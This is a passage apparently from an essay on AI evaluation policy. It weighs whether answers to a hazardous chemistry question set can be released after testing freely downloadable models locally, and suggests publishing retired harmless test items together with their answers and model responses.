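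A waiting period doesn't help in the same way with the chemistry answers, because no patch can make them harmless. An expiry date should therefore lead to a new decision instead of automatic release. Every year, the university could put the 60 questions to several freely downloadable models on its own computers, so that no company received the file. If the models answered 45 of them correctly, publishing those 45 answers would probably add little to what anyone could already get. But readers could use the expert answers to tell which of a model's answers to trust, so the reviewer should also look at how often the models were wrong.

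If an owner keeps harmless items private only to prevent contamination, the owner can publish them once the test is retired. For example, the owner could use the items for two years, replace them, and then publish them with their answers and every model's responses. Developers would gain little by training on a retired test, and outsiders could check whether the old scores were right.
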